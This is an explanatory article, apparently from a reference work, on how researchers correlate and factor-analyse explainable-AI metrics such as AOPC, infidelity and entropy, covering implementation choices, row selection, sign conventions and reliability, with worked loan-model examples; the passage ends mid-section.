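# Correlation and Factor-Analytic Studies of Explanation Metrics

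## Explanation metrics and the two ways they might group

An explanation metric is a formula that scores the quality of an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction. The models are mostly neural networks, and people cannot tell from a network's millions of internal weights why it classified a picture as a goldfish or rejected a loan application. Researchers have written many procedures that try to recover the reasons, but these often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, so researchers use metrics to decide which procedures to trust. The metrics also give conflicting results, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) count more than 400 of them in *Unifying VXAI*.

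In a correlation or factor-analytic study, researchers score the same explanations with many metrics and look at which scores rise and fall together. Metrics may move together because they measure the same property of an explanation, such as its accuracy or simplicity, or because their designers made the same technical choices, such as blanking out pixels with black. How to interpret a table of scores depends largely on which reason applies.

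### Attributions and the missing ground truth

An explainer is a procedure that produces explanations, usually attributions. An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction. The features are the columns of a table or the pixels of an image, and for images a heatmap displays the numbers.

A hypothetical model scores loan applicants by adding three columns, each multiplied by a fixed weight. One applicant scores 3×2 + 1×8 + 2×2 = 18.

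| | Income | Years at address | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| This applicant | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Average applicant | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Attribution against a blank form (all zeros) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Attribution against the average applicant | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both attributions come from one explainer, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input. For a model this simple, that means multiplying each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Years at the address matter most when the reference is a blank form and least when it is the average applicant. Both lists are correct because each compares the applicant with a different reference, and nothing in the model determines which reference to use.

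A prediction can be checked against a label. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that checking an explanation the same way would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explainer is supposed to supply. Human judgement is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten "3". A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible but explains little, because a 3 differs from an 8 partly in the strokes missing on the left. When a heatmap highlights the background, a viewer cannot tell whether the explainer has failed or the model relies on the background.

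Researchers can set up a test in which the correct explanation is known, for example by pasting objects into background scenes and training a model to recognise only the objects or only the scenes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) excludes metrics of this kind from its comparison because they work only on the dataset built for them. Most metrics therefore test an explanation indirectly, by checking for a consequence that should follow if the explanation is good.

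### Four families of metrics

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the 14 metrics it compares into four families by the property each is meant to measure.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually does. The oldest test in common use is the deletion curve of Samek and colleagues. Sort the regions of an image by their attribution, overwrite them one after another with the most relevant first (MoRF), and record the model's output f after each step. If the explanation picked out the right regions, the output falls fast. The area over the curve summarises the fall:

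AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · Σ [f(x) − f(x after k removals)], summed over k = 0, …, L

Here x is the input and L is the number of removals. A larger value is better. Many later studies instead report the area under the curve, for which a smaller value is better.

Faithfulness correlation drops the ordering. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, draw random subsets of features of one fixed size, set each subset to a baseline value (the value that stands in for a removed feature), and correlate the resulting change in output with the sum of the subset's attributions. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error and allows any random perturbation I of the input:

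INFD = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The attribution φ multiplied by the perturbation predicts how much the output will change, E is the average over perturbations, and lower infidelity is better.

**Robustness** metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the explanation of x and the explanation of any input y within a small radius r of x. In practice, researchers estimate it from random samples. Bhatt and colleagues use the same name for a narrower quantity that compares x only with nearby data points for which the model gives the same output.

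**Complexity** metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few features. Bhatt and colleagues divide each attribution's absolute size by the total to get shares p₁, …, p_d, then take the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and ln d when all d features have equal shares. The loan attribution 3, 1, 2 has an entropy of 1.01, and 6, 8, 4 has an entropy of 1.06; the maximum for three features is 1.10. Sparseness applies the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to the same attributions and gives 0.22 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Unlike entropy, the Gini index is higher for simpler explanations.

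**Randomization** metrics test whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new explanation with the original. An explanation that stays the same cannot have depended on the weights. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular explainer, hardly changed.

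A useless explanation can score well on each of the last three properties. Yeh and colleagues note that an explainer that returns the same map for every input has perfect max-sensitivity. An attribution that puts all its weight on one arbitrary pixel has zero entropy. Stassin and colleagues found that pure noise ranks well on randomization metrics because it differs every time. Faithfulness is meant to exclude such cases, which is one reason so much of the argument over metrics concerns that family.

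### Where the implementation choices enter

An implementation choice is a setting of a metric that is not part of the property being measured. The loan applicant's deletion curve depends on several such choices. "Removing" a column means overwriting it with a baseline value, and zero and the average applicant's value are both reasonable. With a baseline of zero, the removal order for the attribution 6, 8, 4 is years, income, savings, and the score runs 18, 10, 4, 0. For the attribution 3, 1, 2, the order is income, savings, years, and the score runs 18, 12, 8, 0. The areas over the curves are as follows:

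| Baseline value | AOPC of 6, 8, 4 | AOPC of 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 8.5 |
| Average applicant | 2.75 | 3.5 |

The explanation computed against zeros scores better when the metric's baseline is zero, but the one computed against averages scores better when the baseline is an average. So an explainer can score better merely because it uses the same baseline as the metric. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that, for infidelity, the best possible explanation depends on the distribution of perturbations. Different distributions make the plain gradient, single-feature occlusion or Shapley values (a game-theoretic division of credit) optimal.

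Image pixels are usually replaced with a constant colour, random noise or blur, and Gevaert and colleagues describe a fault in each. If the constant colour is the dataset mean, pixels already close to it hardly change. Noise destroys the information but adds fine-grained texture that was absent from the training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Blur keeps the image natural but may leave the information in place.

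One can also remove the least relevant features first (LeRF) instead of using MoRF, and reward a curve that stays high. In the loan model, where no column alters the effect of another, the MoRF and LeRF areas of any attribution add up to the same total, 18 with a zero baseline, so both orders must rank explanations alike. This no longer holds when features interact or when removal stops early, as it nearly always does with images. Samek and colleagues, for example, overwrote 15.7% of each picture. When removal stops early, MoRF tests only the top of the ranking and LeRF only the bottom. Gevaert and colleagues show that the insertion test of *RISE* (2018), which adds the most relevant pixels to an empty image, equals LeRF deletion if both continue through every pixel.

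Patch size matters because a model can often recover the information in a single missing pixel from its neighbours. Samek and colleagues therefore overwrote blocks of 9×9 pixels, while other metrics remove whole segments found by an image-segmentation program. Gevaert and colleagues expect an explainer that finds a few very sensitive pixels to do well on pixel-wise deletion and less well on segment deletion. They expect the opposite for an explainer that finds the right regions.

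The last step, aggregation, turns many numbers into one score. An area score such as AOPC depends only on the order of the features. The attribution 1, 100, 0 puts the loan columns in the same order as 6, 8, 4, so it gets the same AOPC even though its amounts are far off. Faithfulness correlation, with one column removed at a time and a zero baseline, is 1 for 6, 8, 4 and 0.87 for 1, 100, 0. The attribution 3, 1, 2 scores −0.5 on that test but has an infidelity of zero, the perfect score, for every possible perturbation. This is because 3, 1, 2 are the model's weights, and infidelity multiplies attributions by the perturbation before comparing them with the change in the model's output. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing such rates of change separately from attributions that are already amounts, which is easy to overlook when software prints both in one table.

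Robustness and randomization metrics also have settings. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations by rank correlation, with and without the attributions' signs. When they kept the signs, the similarity of Integrated Gradients maps to the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the model's top layers, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reduces a broad class of faithfulness metrics to three parts: the inputs the metric compares, the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation rule. *DeepFaith* (2025) likewise assembles ten faithfulness metrics from a few interchangeable parts. Some of the agreement between metrics may therefore come from the parts they share. Shanklin and colleagues would add that some of these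 choices are part of what faithfulness means. This is disputed, and anyone labelling metrics for a study has to address the dispute first.

### Measuring agreement between metrics

A correlation coefficient measures how well two metrics agree when they score the same explainers, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, and a single explainer with extreme scores can dominate it. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both metrics rank the explainers in the same order, regardless of the gaps between scores. Kendall's τ compares how the two metrics order each pair of explainers. If they order p pairs the same way and q pairs oppositely, with no ties, then τ = (p − q)/(p + q). For example, five explainers form ten pairs, so if the metrics order eight of them the same way and two oppositely,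 τ = 0.6.

Rank correlation coefficients suit this work because the metrics have different units. Infidelity is measured in squared units of model output, for example, and entropy in logarithmic units. The analyst must also reverse the sign of metrics for which lower is better, or they will correlate negatively with higher-is-better metrics that agree with them. A correlation matrix lists the coefficient for every pair of metrics, and the two accounts of how metrics group predict different patterns in it.

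### Two predictions about one matrix

If metrics group by the property they are meant to measure, faithfulness metrics correlate with one another whatever their baseline value, patch size or aggregation, and correlate less with robustness or complexity metrics. If they group by implementation instead, metrics that share a perturbation or a formula correlate whatever they were designed to measure, and two faithfulness metrics built from different parts may correlate only weakly. Many pairs of metrics don't help distinguish between these accounts.

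| Pair of metrics | What they share | Prediction if by property | Prediction if by implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area with black pixels; infidelity with noise | Property only | High | Low |
| Deletion area; similarity under weight randomization, also summarised as an area | Aggregation only | Low | High |
| Infidelity with noise; max-sensitivity with noise | Kind of perturbation only | Low | High |
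| Entropy; Gini sparseness | Property and most of the formula | High | High |
| Deletion area; entropy | Neither | Low | Low |

In the fourth row, entropy and the Gini index both measure how unequal the same attributions are, so a high correlation between them is almost guaranteed by arithmetic and supports neither account. A study whose same-property pairs are all like this will find that metrics group neatly by property, without having tested either account.

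Grouping by property requires only that metrics correlate more strongly within a property than across properties. Correlations across properties can be above zero, because the properties can be related. Yeh and colleagues showed that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, if the averaging is moderate, its infidelity too. An explainer that smooths may therefore score well on robustness and faithfulness because it has both properties. The two accounts are also compatible, since a score can depend on both the property measured and the method of measuring it. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a design from psychology, is used to separate these two effects.

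The result affects which metrics a study computes and reports. If two metrics are redundant, a study can drop one, which may save a lot of computing time. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours, with five jobs in parallel, to compute a single robustness metric for a single explainer. They call two metrics potentially redundant above τ = 0.9, which means that both put at least 95% of the pairs they rank in the same order. If faithfulness metrics group by property, a paper may report one or two of them to represent the rest. If they group by implementation, a new explainer's wins on three deletion scores that all use black pixels are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

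Averaging is riskier still, because the mean of several metrics is a better measurement than any one of them only when they all measure the same thing with independent errors. Otherwise the mean gives the most weight to whichever implementation has the most entries in the list. For the loan applicant, averaging the ranks from the two baseline values produces a tie between 6, 8, 4 and 3, 1, 2, which hides the fact that each was the better answer to a different question. Lenders in the United States must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues discuss explainers as a source of those reasons. If a lender picks its explainer by faithfulness score, the choice between zeros and averages as baseline values could determine which reasons the applicant reads.

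## Labelling the metrics and building the score table

Before computing any correlation between metrics, a researcher decides how to label the metrics and what the rows of the score table represent. Both decisions limit what the correlations can show. Each label records the property the metric is meant to measure and the implementation choices behind it. The table has one column per metric, and its rows could be images, explainers or something else.

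### The coding sheet

A coding sheet has one line per metric and one column per choice. This one covers nine common metrics, each in one typical setting.

| Metric | Claimed property | What the metric changes | Replacement or noise | Used from the attribution | Aggregation | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC (deletion) | Faithfulness | Image regions, most relevant first | Random pixel values | Order | Mean drop in output | Higher |
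| Insertion area | Faithfulness | Pixels restored, most relevant first | Blurred copy of the image | Order | Area under curve | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | Random subsets of one size | Dataset mean | Amounts | Pearson correlation | Higher |
| Infidelity | Faithfulness | All features at once | Gaussian noise | Rates of change | Mean squared error | Lower |
| PGI | Faithfulness | Highest-ranked features | Gaussian noise | Order | Mean absolute change in output | Higher |
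| Max-sensitivity | Robustness | All features at once | Noise within a small radius | Amounts | Maximum distance | Lower |
| Entropy | Complexity | Nothing | None | Absolute shares | Entropy | Lower |
| Sparseness | Complexity | Nothing | None | Absolute amounts | Gini index | Higher |
| Weight randomization | Randomization | The model's weights | Random weights | Order | Rank correlation with the original | Lower |

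PGI, the prediction gap on important features, comes from the OpenXAI benchmark. It measures how much a model's output changes when noise is added to the important features. PGU adds the noise to the unimportant features instead, so a smaller change is better.

Each line of the sheet describes one setting of a metric, so a metric can take up several lines. For example, deletion with black pixels and deletion with blur need separate lines because the study has to compare them. The settings should come from the code that produced the scores, since a library's defaults may differ from those in the original paper. It also helps if a second person fills in the sheet independently and both people finish before seeing any correlations, because it is easy to find a label that fits a pattern they have already seen.

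Reading down a column shows which metrics could correlate for reasons other than their property. PGI and max-sensitivity, for example, both add noise.

Explainers have settings too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between explainers to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing relevance back through a network. Common references are all zeros, the dataset mean, a sample of training data and a blurred image, and metrics often use the same values as baselines. Recording an explainer's settings shows where they match a metric's, as in the loan example. Two deletion metrics may correlate simply because both match the same explainer.

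### Assigning properties

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the property column. Dembinsky and colleagues considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one. They merged the metrics into 41 groups with similar methods, then marked which of seven properties each group measures. Their fidelity, continuity and parsimony correspond roughly to faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The other four are plausibility (agreement with human expectations), coverage, consistency across repeated runs, and efficiency.

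A group can have a full or partial mark for a property. Of the 41 groups, 32 have a single property, four have two equal properties, and five have a main property and a partial second one. Fidelity is by far the most common property, with 18 full marks and three partial ones.

Stassin and colleagues treat randomization as a separate family of metrics, as does Quantus, a widely used software library of explanation metrics, but Dembinsky and colleagues put the weight-randomization test under fidelity. If metrics group by property, a deletion score and a weight-randomization score should correlate weakly under the Quantus labels and strongly under Dembinsky and colleagues' labels. The same correlation would therefore count for the property account in a study that used one set of labels and against it in a study that used the other.

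The review's label seems better here. "Randomization" describes what the researcher does to the model, so it belongs in the column for what the metric changes. If it is also entered as a property, property and procedure will necessarily match for those metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues object similarly to the "axiomatic" category in Quantus, which they say describes a mechanism rather than a quality of explanations.

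Other labels are less easy to settle:

- Some frameworks separate correctness (whatever the explanation includes is true of the model) from completeness (the explanation leaves nothing important out). Dembinsky and colleagues merge them into fidelity because they find the two hard to evaluate in isolation. Anyone who adopts the merged label is predicting that tests of the two will correlate.
- Some frameworks also expect an explainer to give similar explanations for different models trained on the same data, and call this consistency. Dembinsky and colleagues reject that definition, since two models can make the same prediction for different reasons.
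- Comparison with a known correct answer is the largest group, with 119 references, and the review marks it as both plausibility and fidelity. When the "correct answer" is a person's annotation, the score may show only that the explanation looks right to people.

When a metric could reasonably be given a second label, it helps to record both labels and run the analysis under each. A finding is weak if it depends on how weight randomization is labelled.

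The review also shows how hard it is to separate the property a metric measures from the procedure it uses. It sorts the groups by how much they interfere with the model or its input, from inspecting the explanation alone to retraining the model. Every continuity group changes the input or the model, while no parsimony group does. If complexity metrics cluster together, correlations between existing metrics therefore can't show whether they do so because they measure the same property or because they all leave the input and the model alone. Fidelity is the only property found at every level of interference, so it offers the best chance of distinguishing these two explanations.

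The review sorts metrics into 41 groups and treats differences in perturbation, normalization and similarity measure within a group as "interchangeable parameters". One group, for perturbation tests guided by the attribution, has 75 references. This grouping is sensible for a catalogue, but it assumes that these choices do not affect what a metric measures. A correlation study sets out to test that assumption, and it could not do so if it sampled only one metric from each group.

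### Whether faithfulness is one property

Shanklin and colleagues dispute that assumption. They put their three parts of a faithfulness metric into one formula:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's output score. Each comparison ω pairs x with an altered input x′, and ν is the rule for choosing the comparisons. The function ℓ turns s(x) and s(x′) into a mark for or against the explanation, and A combines the marks. For infidelity, ν is the noise distribution, ℓ is the negative squared gap between the predicted and actual change in output, and A is the mean.

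They rewrite eight metrics this way and require each rewritten version to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. The eight fall into three groups:

| What the metric tests | Metrics | What a good explanation achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | Attributions predict or track changes in output |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI | Disturbing the chosen features changes the output |
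| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency, insertion area, PGU | Keeping the chosen features preserves the output, or disturbing the rest leaves it alone |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after deleting the chosen words, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the others. AOPC has the same ℓ and A as comprehensiveness and differs only in the comparisons, because it removes sets of several sizes.

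Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why such metrics might disagree. Researchers may hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, for example whether an explanation must match the model's internal computation or only its behaviour. They may share one idea but fill in its details differently for different uses. Or they may agree on what to measure and differ only in how they estimate it, in which case the disagreement is measurement error.

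They argue that the eight metrics mostly differ in the second way. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so checking it requires a definite claim. A list of highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a forecast of how the output will change, or only a ranking. Calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify which of these claims it makes, so two metrics can disagree without either being wrong.

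The proof uses a model with four on-off features and three attributions. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the chosen features are the two with the highest attribution values.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
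| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. If these three attributions were the rows of a score table, and higher scores were better on every metric, Kendall's τ would be −1 between infidelity and comprehensiveness, −0.33 between infidelity and sufficiency, and 0.33 between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The example involves no noise or sampling, so a low correlation between faithfulness metrics need not mean that any of them is a poor measure.

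But the example shows only that such disagreement can happen. Two metrics that rank one contrived pair of explanations in opposite orders could still correlate at 0.95 on real explanations. The features in this model also interact strongly. If features did not interact and both metrics used the same baseline value, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would have to rank explanations identically, as MoRF and LeRF do in the loan model.

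Researchers can test this argument using synthetic data with adjustable interactions. If two metrics disagree because one measures dependence and the other measures retained support, their correlation should rise as the model gets closer to having no interactions. If the correlation stays low, something else is causing the disagreement, perhaps the replacement values or noisy estimates.

The formal scheme admits only metrics that evaluate a fixed model by its outputs. It excludes tests that retrain the model, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison leaves out some rival ideas of faithfulness. This makes the claim that all eight metrics share one standard of accuracy weaker than it appears.

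They also concede that the baseline value, the input used to replace removed features, might be part of what the explanation is about or only a way of estimating it. The answer depends on the use, and the baseline is one of the implementation choices a correlation study most needs to classify.

For a refused loan, there is some official guidance on choosing the reference. A US commentary on the lending rules gives comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method, and Shanklin and colleagues take this as support for a reference close to the approval threshold. Other choices remain open even then, such as how to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split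 the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the paired factors would remove all 4 points. Image benchmarks have no applicant or regulation, and usually provide no basis for choosing between black pixels and blur as the reference.

The coding sheet should therefore have another column for whether a faithfulness metric tests correspondence, dependence or retained support. The baseline value should keep its own column. A low correlation between metrics from different groups may then reflect a real difference in what they test, but that explanation is much less plausible for two dependence metrics that differ only in their replacement values. The completed sheet can later be used to test statistically which columns best predict the correlations.

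### Choosing the rows

Suppose two metrics score three images under explainers A and B, and higher scores are better on both metrics. Each cell gives the first metric's score, then the second's.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Explainer B | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 |

The correlation is −1 within each explainer, but pooling all six pairs gives about +0.86. Both metrics have a mean of 5, the products of the deviations from the mean add up to 50, and the squared deviations add up to 58 for each metric, so the correlation is 50/58. The sum of 50 consists of 54 from the gap between the explainers and −4 from the differences between images, so the pooled correlation is almost no help in judging how the metrics relate across images.

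Neither answer is wrong, because they answer different questions:

| Rows | What a high correlation means |
|---|---|
| Images, within one explainer | The metrics agree on which images the explainer handles well |
| Explainers, within one image | The metrics agree on which explainer did best on that image |
| Explainer averages | The metrics agree on which explainer is best overall |
| Every image under every explainer | A mixture of the above |

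Metrics need to agree about explainers if they are used to choose one, but about images if they are used to flag individual explanations as untrustworthy. In the example, the two metrics would flag opposite images. Matrices from different image studies can be compared only if the studies used the same kind of row.

Averaging scores over images leaves few rows, because each explainer gets only one. A study with two explainers gets a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 unless they tie, and a study with ten has only ten points per correlation, however many images it used.

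Pooling gives many rows for factor analysis, but the result depends on which explainers the study includes. If B's scores were much higher still, Pearson's coefficient would approach 1 although nothing about the images had changed. Adding a very bad explainer, such as random noise, has a similar effect if every metric scores it badly. Rank coefficients reduce this effect but don't remove it. On the six pooled pairs, Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's τ are still positive, at 0.54 and 0.2.

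The pooled rows are also not independent. A deletion score depends partly on the model's initial confidence. An output that starts at 0.95 can fall much further than one that starts at 0.30, whichever explainer chose the pixels, so an image's scores under different explainers tend to be high or low together. With 1,000 images and eight explainers, the table has 8,000 rows, and a standard significance test that treats them as independent will give p-values that are far too small.

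One remedy is to compute the correlation within each image, or within each explainer, and then average the results. To get a margin of error, the analyst can resample whole images, keeping each image's eight rows together. This margin of error covers only uncertainty about images, and a conclusion about explainers in general still rests on a sample of eight explainers.

### Orienting the signs

Multiplying each lower-is-better metric by −1 makes higher scores better in every column. Taking reciprocals would also reverse the order of positive scores, but it changes the spacing between them and so changes Pearson's coefficient.

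A metric's definition determines whether higher or lower scores are better, and its name is a poor guide. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's output is lost when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite. For weight randomization, a higher similarity score is worse.

Flipping a metric's sign because it correlates negatively with the others is a mistake, since it guarantees agreement and hides real conflicts. For instance, if entropy still correlates negatively with a faithfulness metric once both have the right sign, the simpler explanations in the study tended to be less faithful.

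### A study that reports both kinds of correlation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a new metric and compare it with five established ones, using pooled and unpooled rows. The metric tests whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. For each feature, they draw a curve showing its effect at each value. To predict a new case, they read each feature's effect off its curve and add the effects. The score is R², the share of variation in the model's predictions that these sums reproduce on unseen data. For the loan model, the curves are straight lines with slopes 3, 1 and 2, and their sum plus a constant is the model itself.

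Selbæk and Hammer scored four explainers. Partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) directly produce a curve for each feature. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, produce attributions, so they averaged these within 20 bins of each feature's values to get curves. They compared the metrics on 13 real tabular datasets, using four kinds of model and 20 random splits into training and test data, which gives 1,040 cells, one for each combination of dataset, model and split.

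The five other metrics scored the same explanations on 200 held-out cases. Infidelity used 50 Gaussian perturbations with a scale of 0.2 standard deviations. Faithfulness correlation replaced 50 random subsets, each with 30% of the features, by the training mean. Max-sensitivity used 20 perturbations within 0.1 standard deviations. Complexity (entropy) and sparseness have no such settings. These are the Spearman correlations with the new metric:

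| Established metric | Pooled | p-value of pooled figure | Within a cell, averaged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.433 (0.403 to 0.463) |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | Rounds to 0 | 0.452 (0.422 to 0.481) |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 0.035 (−0.001 to 0.071) |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 (−0.033 to 0.038) |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 3.2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.012 (−0.024 to 0.047) |

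"Within a cell" here means ranking the four explainers against each other for one model on one split. This corresponds to comparing explainers within one image, whereas the −1 in the worked example came from comparing images within one explainer.

A reader of the pooled column would conclude that the new metric resembles faithfulness correlation and has little to do with infidelity. Within cells, the new metric is about equally close to both of these faithfulness metrics and almost unrelated to the three robustness and complexity metrics, which fits the property account much better.

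Selbæk and Hammer do not explain the shift, but differences between datasets probably account for much of it. Infidelity has units that depend on the model's output, which is a probability in the eight classification datasets and a quantity such as wind speed in the five regression datasets, while R² has no units. The largest possible entropy depends on the number of features, which ranges from 5 to 57 across the datasets, so pooled entropy partly measures the number of features. Ranking explainers within a cell removes both effects.

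Each within-cell correlation covers only four explainers, so Spearman's coefficient can take only 11 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The figure for a single cell therefore means little, and only the average is informative. The direction of the scores is also unclear. Selbæk and Hammer state that they read each metric in its intended direction for a later test, but they give no direction for these correlations. Complexity and sparseness have opposite signs in the pooled column, which unreversed scores would tend to produce. If infidelity were also unreversed, 0.433 would mean disagreement, but they interpret it as agreement, so they presumably reversed it.

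The tiny p-values match a calculation that treats all 4,160 combinations of cell and explainer as independent. The combinations are dependent because two random splits of one dataset share about three quarters of their training rows, and all four models learn from the same data. Selbæk and Hammer use the term pseudoreplication for treating such results as independent. For their main comparisons of explainers, they average the results to one value per dataset, which leaves 13 values, and they describe the correlations between metrics as exploratory. With 13 observations, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, far above 0.120. The narrow within-cell intervals also treat the 1,040 cells as independent.

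The study also does not show why the correlations with the two faithfulness metrics are no higher than about 0.45. The new metric has a different formula from the others and is the only one that builds a predictor and tests it on new data. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the second difference matters more, but acknowledge that their design does not separate the two. Separating them would require metrics that differ in only one column of the coding sheet.

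They also ran a test that, unlike a correlation, can reveal error. They deliberately damaged explanations and counted how often each metric scored the intact version higher, where 50% is chance. In the harshest version, they shuffled each curve's values, so that every effect kept its size but belonged to the wrong feature value. Faithfulness correlation scored the intact explanation higher 99.8% of the time, and the new metric did so 99.5% of the time. Infidelity did so only 34.7% of the time, although it reached 96.2% when the damage was heavy random noise. Complexity and sparseness were below chance at every level of damage, which is less surprising because neither is meant to measure faithfulness. The new metric may have had some advantage, since it is calculated from curves and the test damages curves.

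A shuffled curve is wrong whether one takes the explanation as a forecast, a ranking or a selection of features, so the argument that metrics may legitimately test different claims does not excuse infidelity's result here. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that infidelity mostly responds to the size of attributions. A simpler reason may be that infidelity with added noise is designed for rates of change, while the explanations in this study are amounts, and Selbæk and Hammer describe no conversion. Filling in the coding sheet would have revealed this possible mismatch.

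In the loan model, this mismatch gives the correct attribution a worse infidelity score than two wrong ones. The correct amounts against a blank form, 6, 8 and 4, have an infidelity of 62 times the noise variance. Assigning the same amounts to the wrong columns, as 8, 4 and 6, lowers the multiple to 50, and an attribution of all zeros lowers it to 14. If the same mismatch occurred in the study, the within-cell correlation of 0.433 is also affected by it, and is weak evidence of how well infidelity would agree with the new metric if both received the kind of attribution they were designed for.

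## Checking reliability before reading any correlation

Two metrics of the same property can correlate weakly because each is noisy. Faithfulness correlation, for example, depends on which random subsets of features the software draws, so running it twice on one explanation gives two different scores. If a metric's scores from repeated runs correlate poorly with each other, they can't correlate well with another metric's scores. Reliability is the degree to which a metric gives the same result when something irrelevant changes. Researchers need to estimate it before concluding from a low correlation that two metrics measure different things.

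### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each score is a true value plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. A metric's reliability is then the share of the variance in its scores that comes from the true values. Errors add to the variance of each metric but not to the covariance between the two, so they shrink the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

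Psychologists call this effect attenuation. If two metrics have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, they would correlate at only about 0.45, the square root of 0.4 × 0.5, even if they measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.67.

The formula is exact for Pearson's coefficient and approximate for rank coefficients. It also requires the errors to be independent. If two deletion metrics fill in pixels with the same random colours, they share some of their errors, and their correlation may be too high.

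The reliability estimate has to match the rows of the score table. When the rows are images under one explainer, the researcher can run each metric twice on the same explanations with new random draws and correlate the two runs. When the rows are explainer averages, the researcher has to check whether the averages would change with a different set of images. Entropy involves no random draws, so repeated runs on the same explanations give identical scores, but its averages can still change with the images.

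### Images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, brought these ideas from psychological testing to explanation metrics. In their analogy, the neural network is the person tested and the explainers are a battery of tests. Each image is a rater who administers the whole battery, and the metric is the scoring system. Three kinds of reliability follow:

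- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the explainers in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the same images get high scores whichever explainer the metric is scoring.
- Internal consistency is high if different metrics of one property agree about a single explainer's maps.

They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They scored four explainers on all 10,000 test images. Sensitivity uses the size of the model's gradient at each pixel, gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance back through the network's layers. The fourth was a version of SHAP. As a control, they added an edge detector, which traces outlines and ignores the network.

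The metrics were AOPC with MoRF, AOPC with LeRF, and "Faithfulness", a form of faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time. Each metric replaced pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours. The AOPC tests removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels.

To measure inter-rater reliability, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

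α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values mean systematic disagreement. Here is a small example in which three images rank three explainers:

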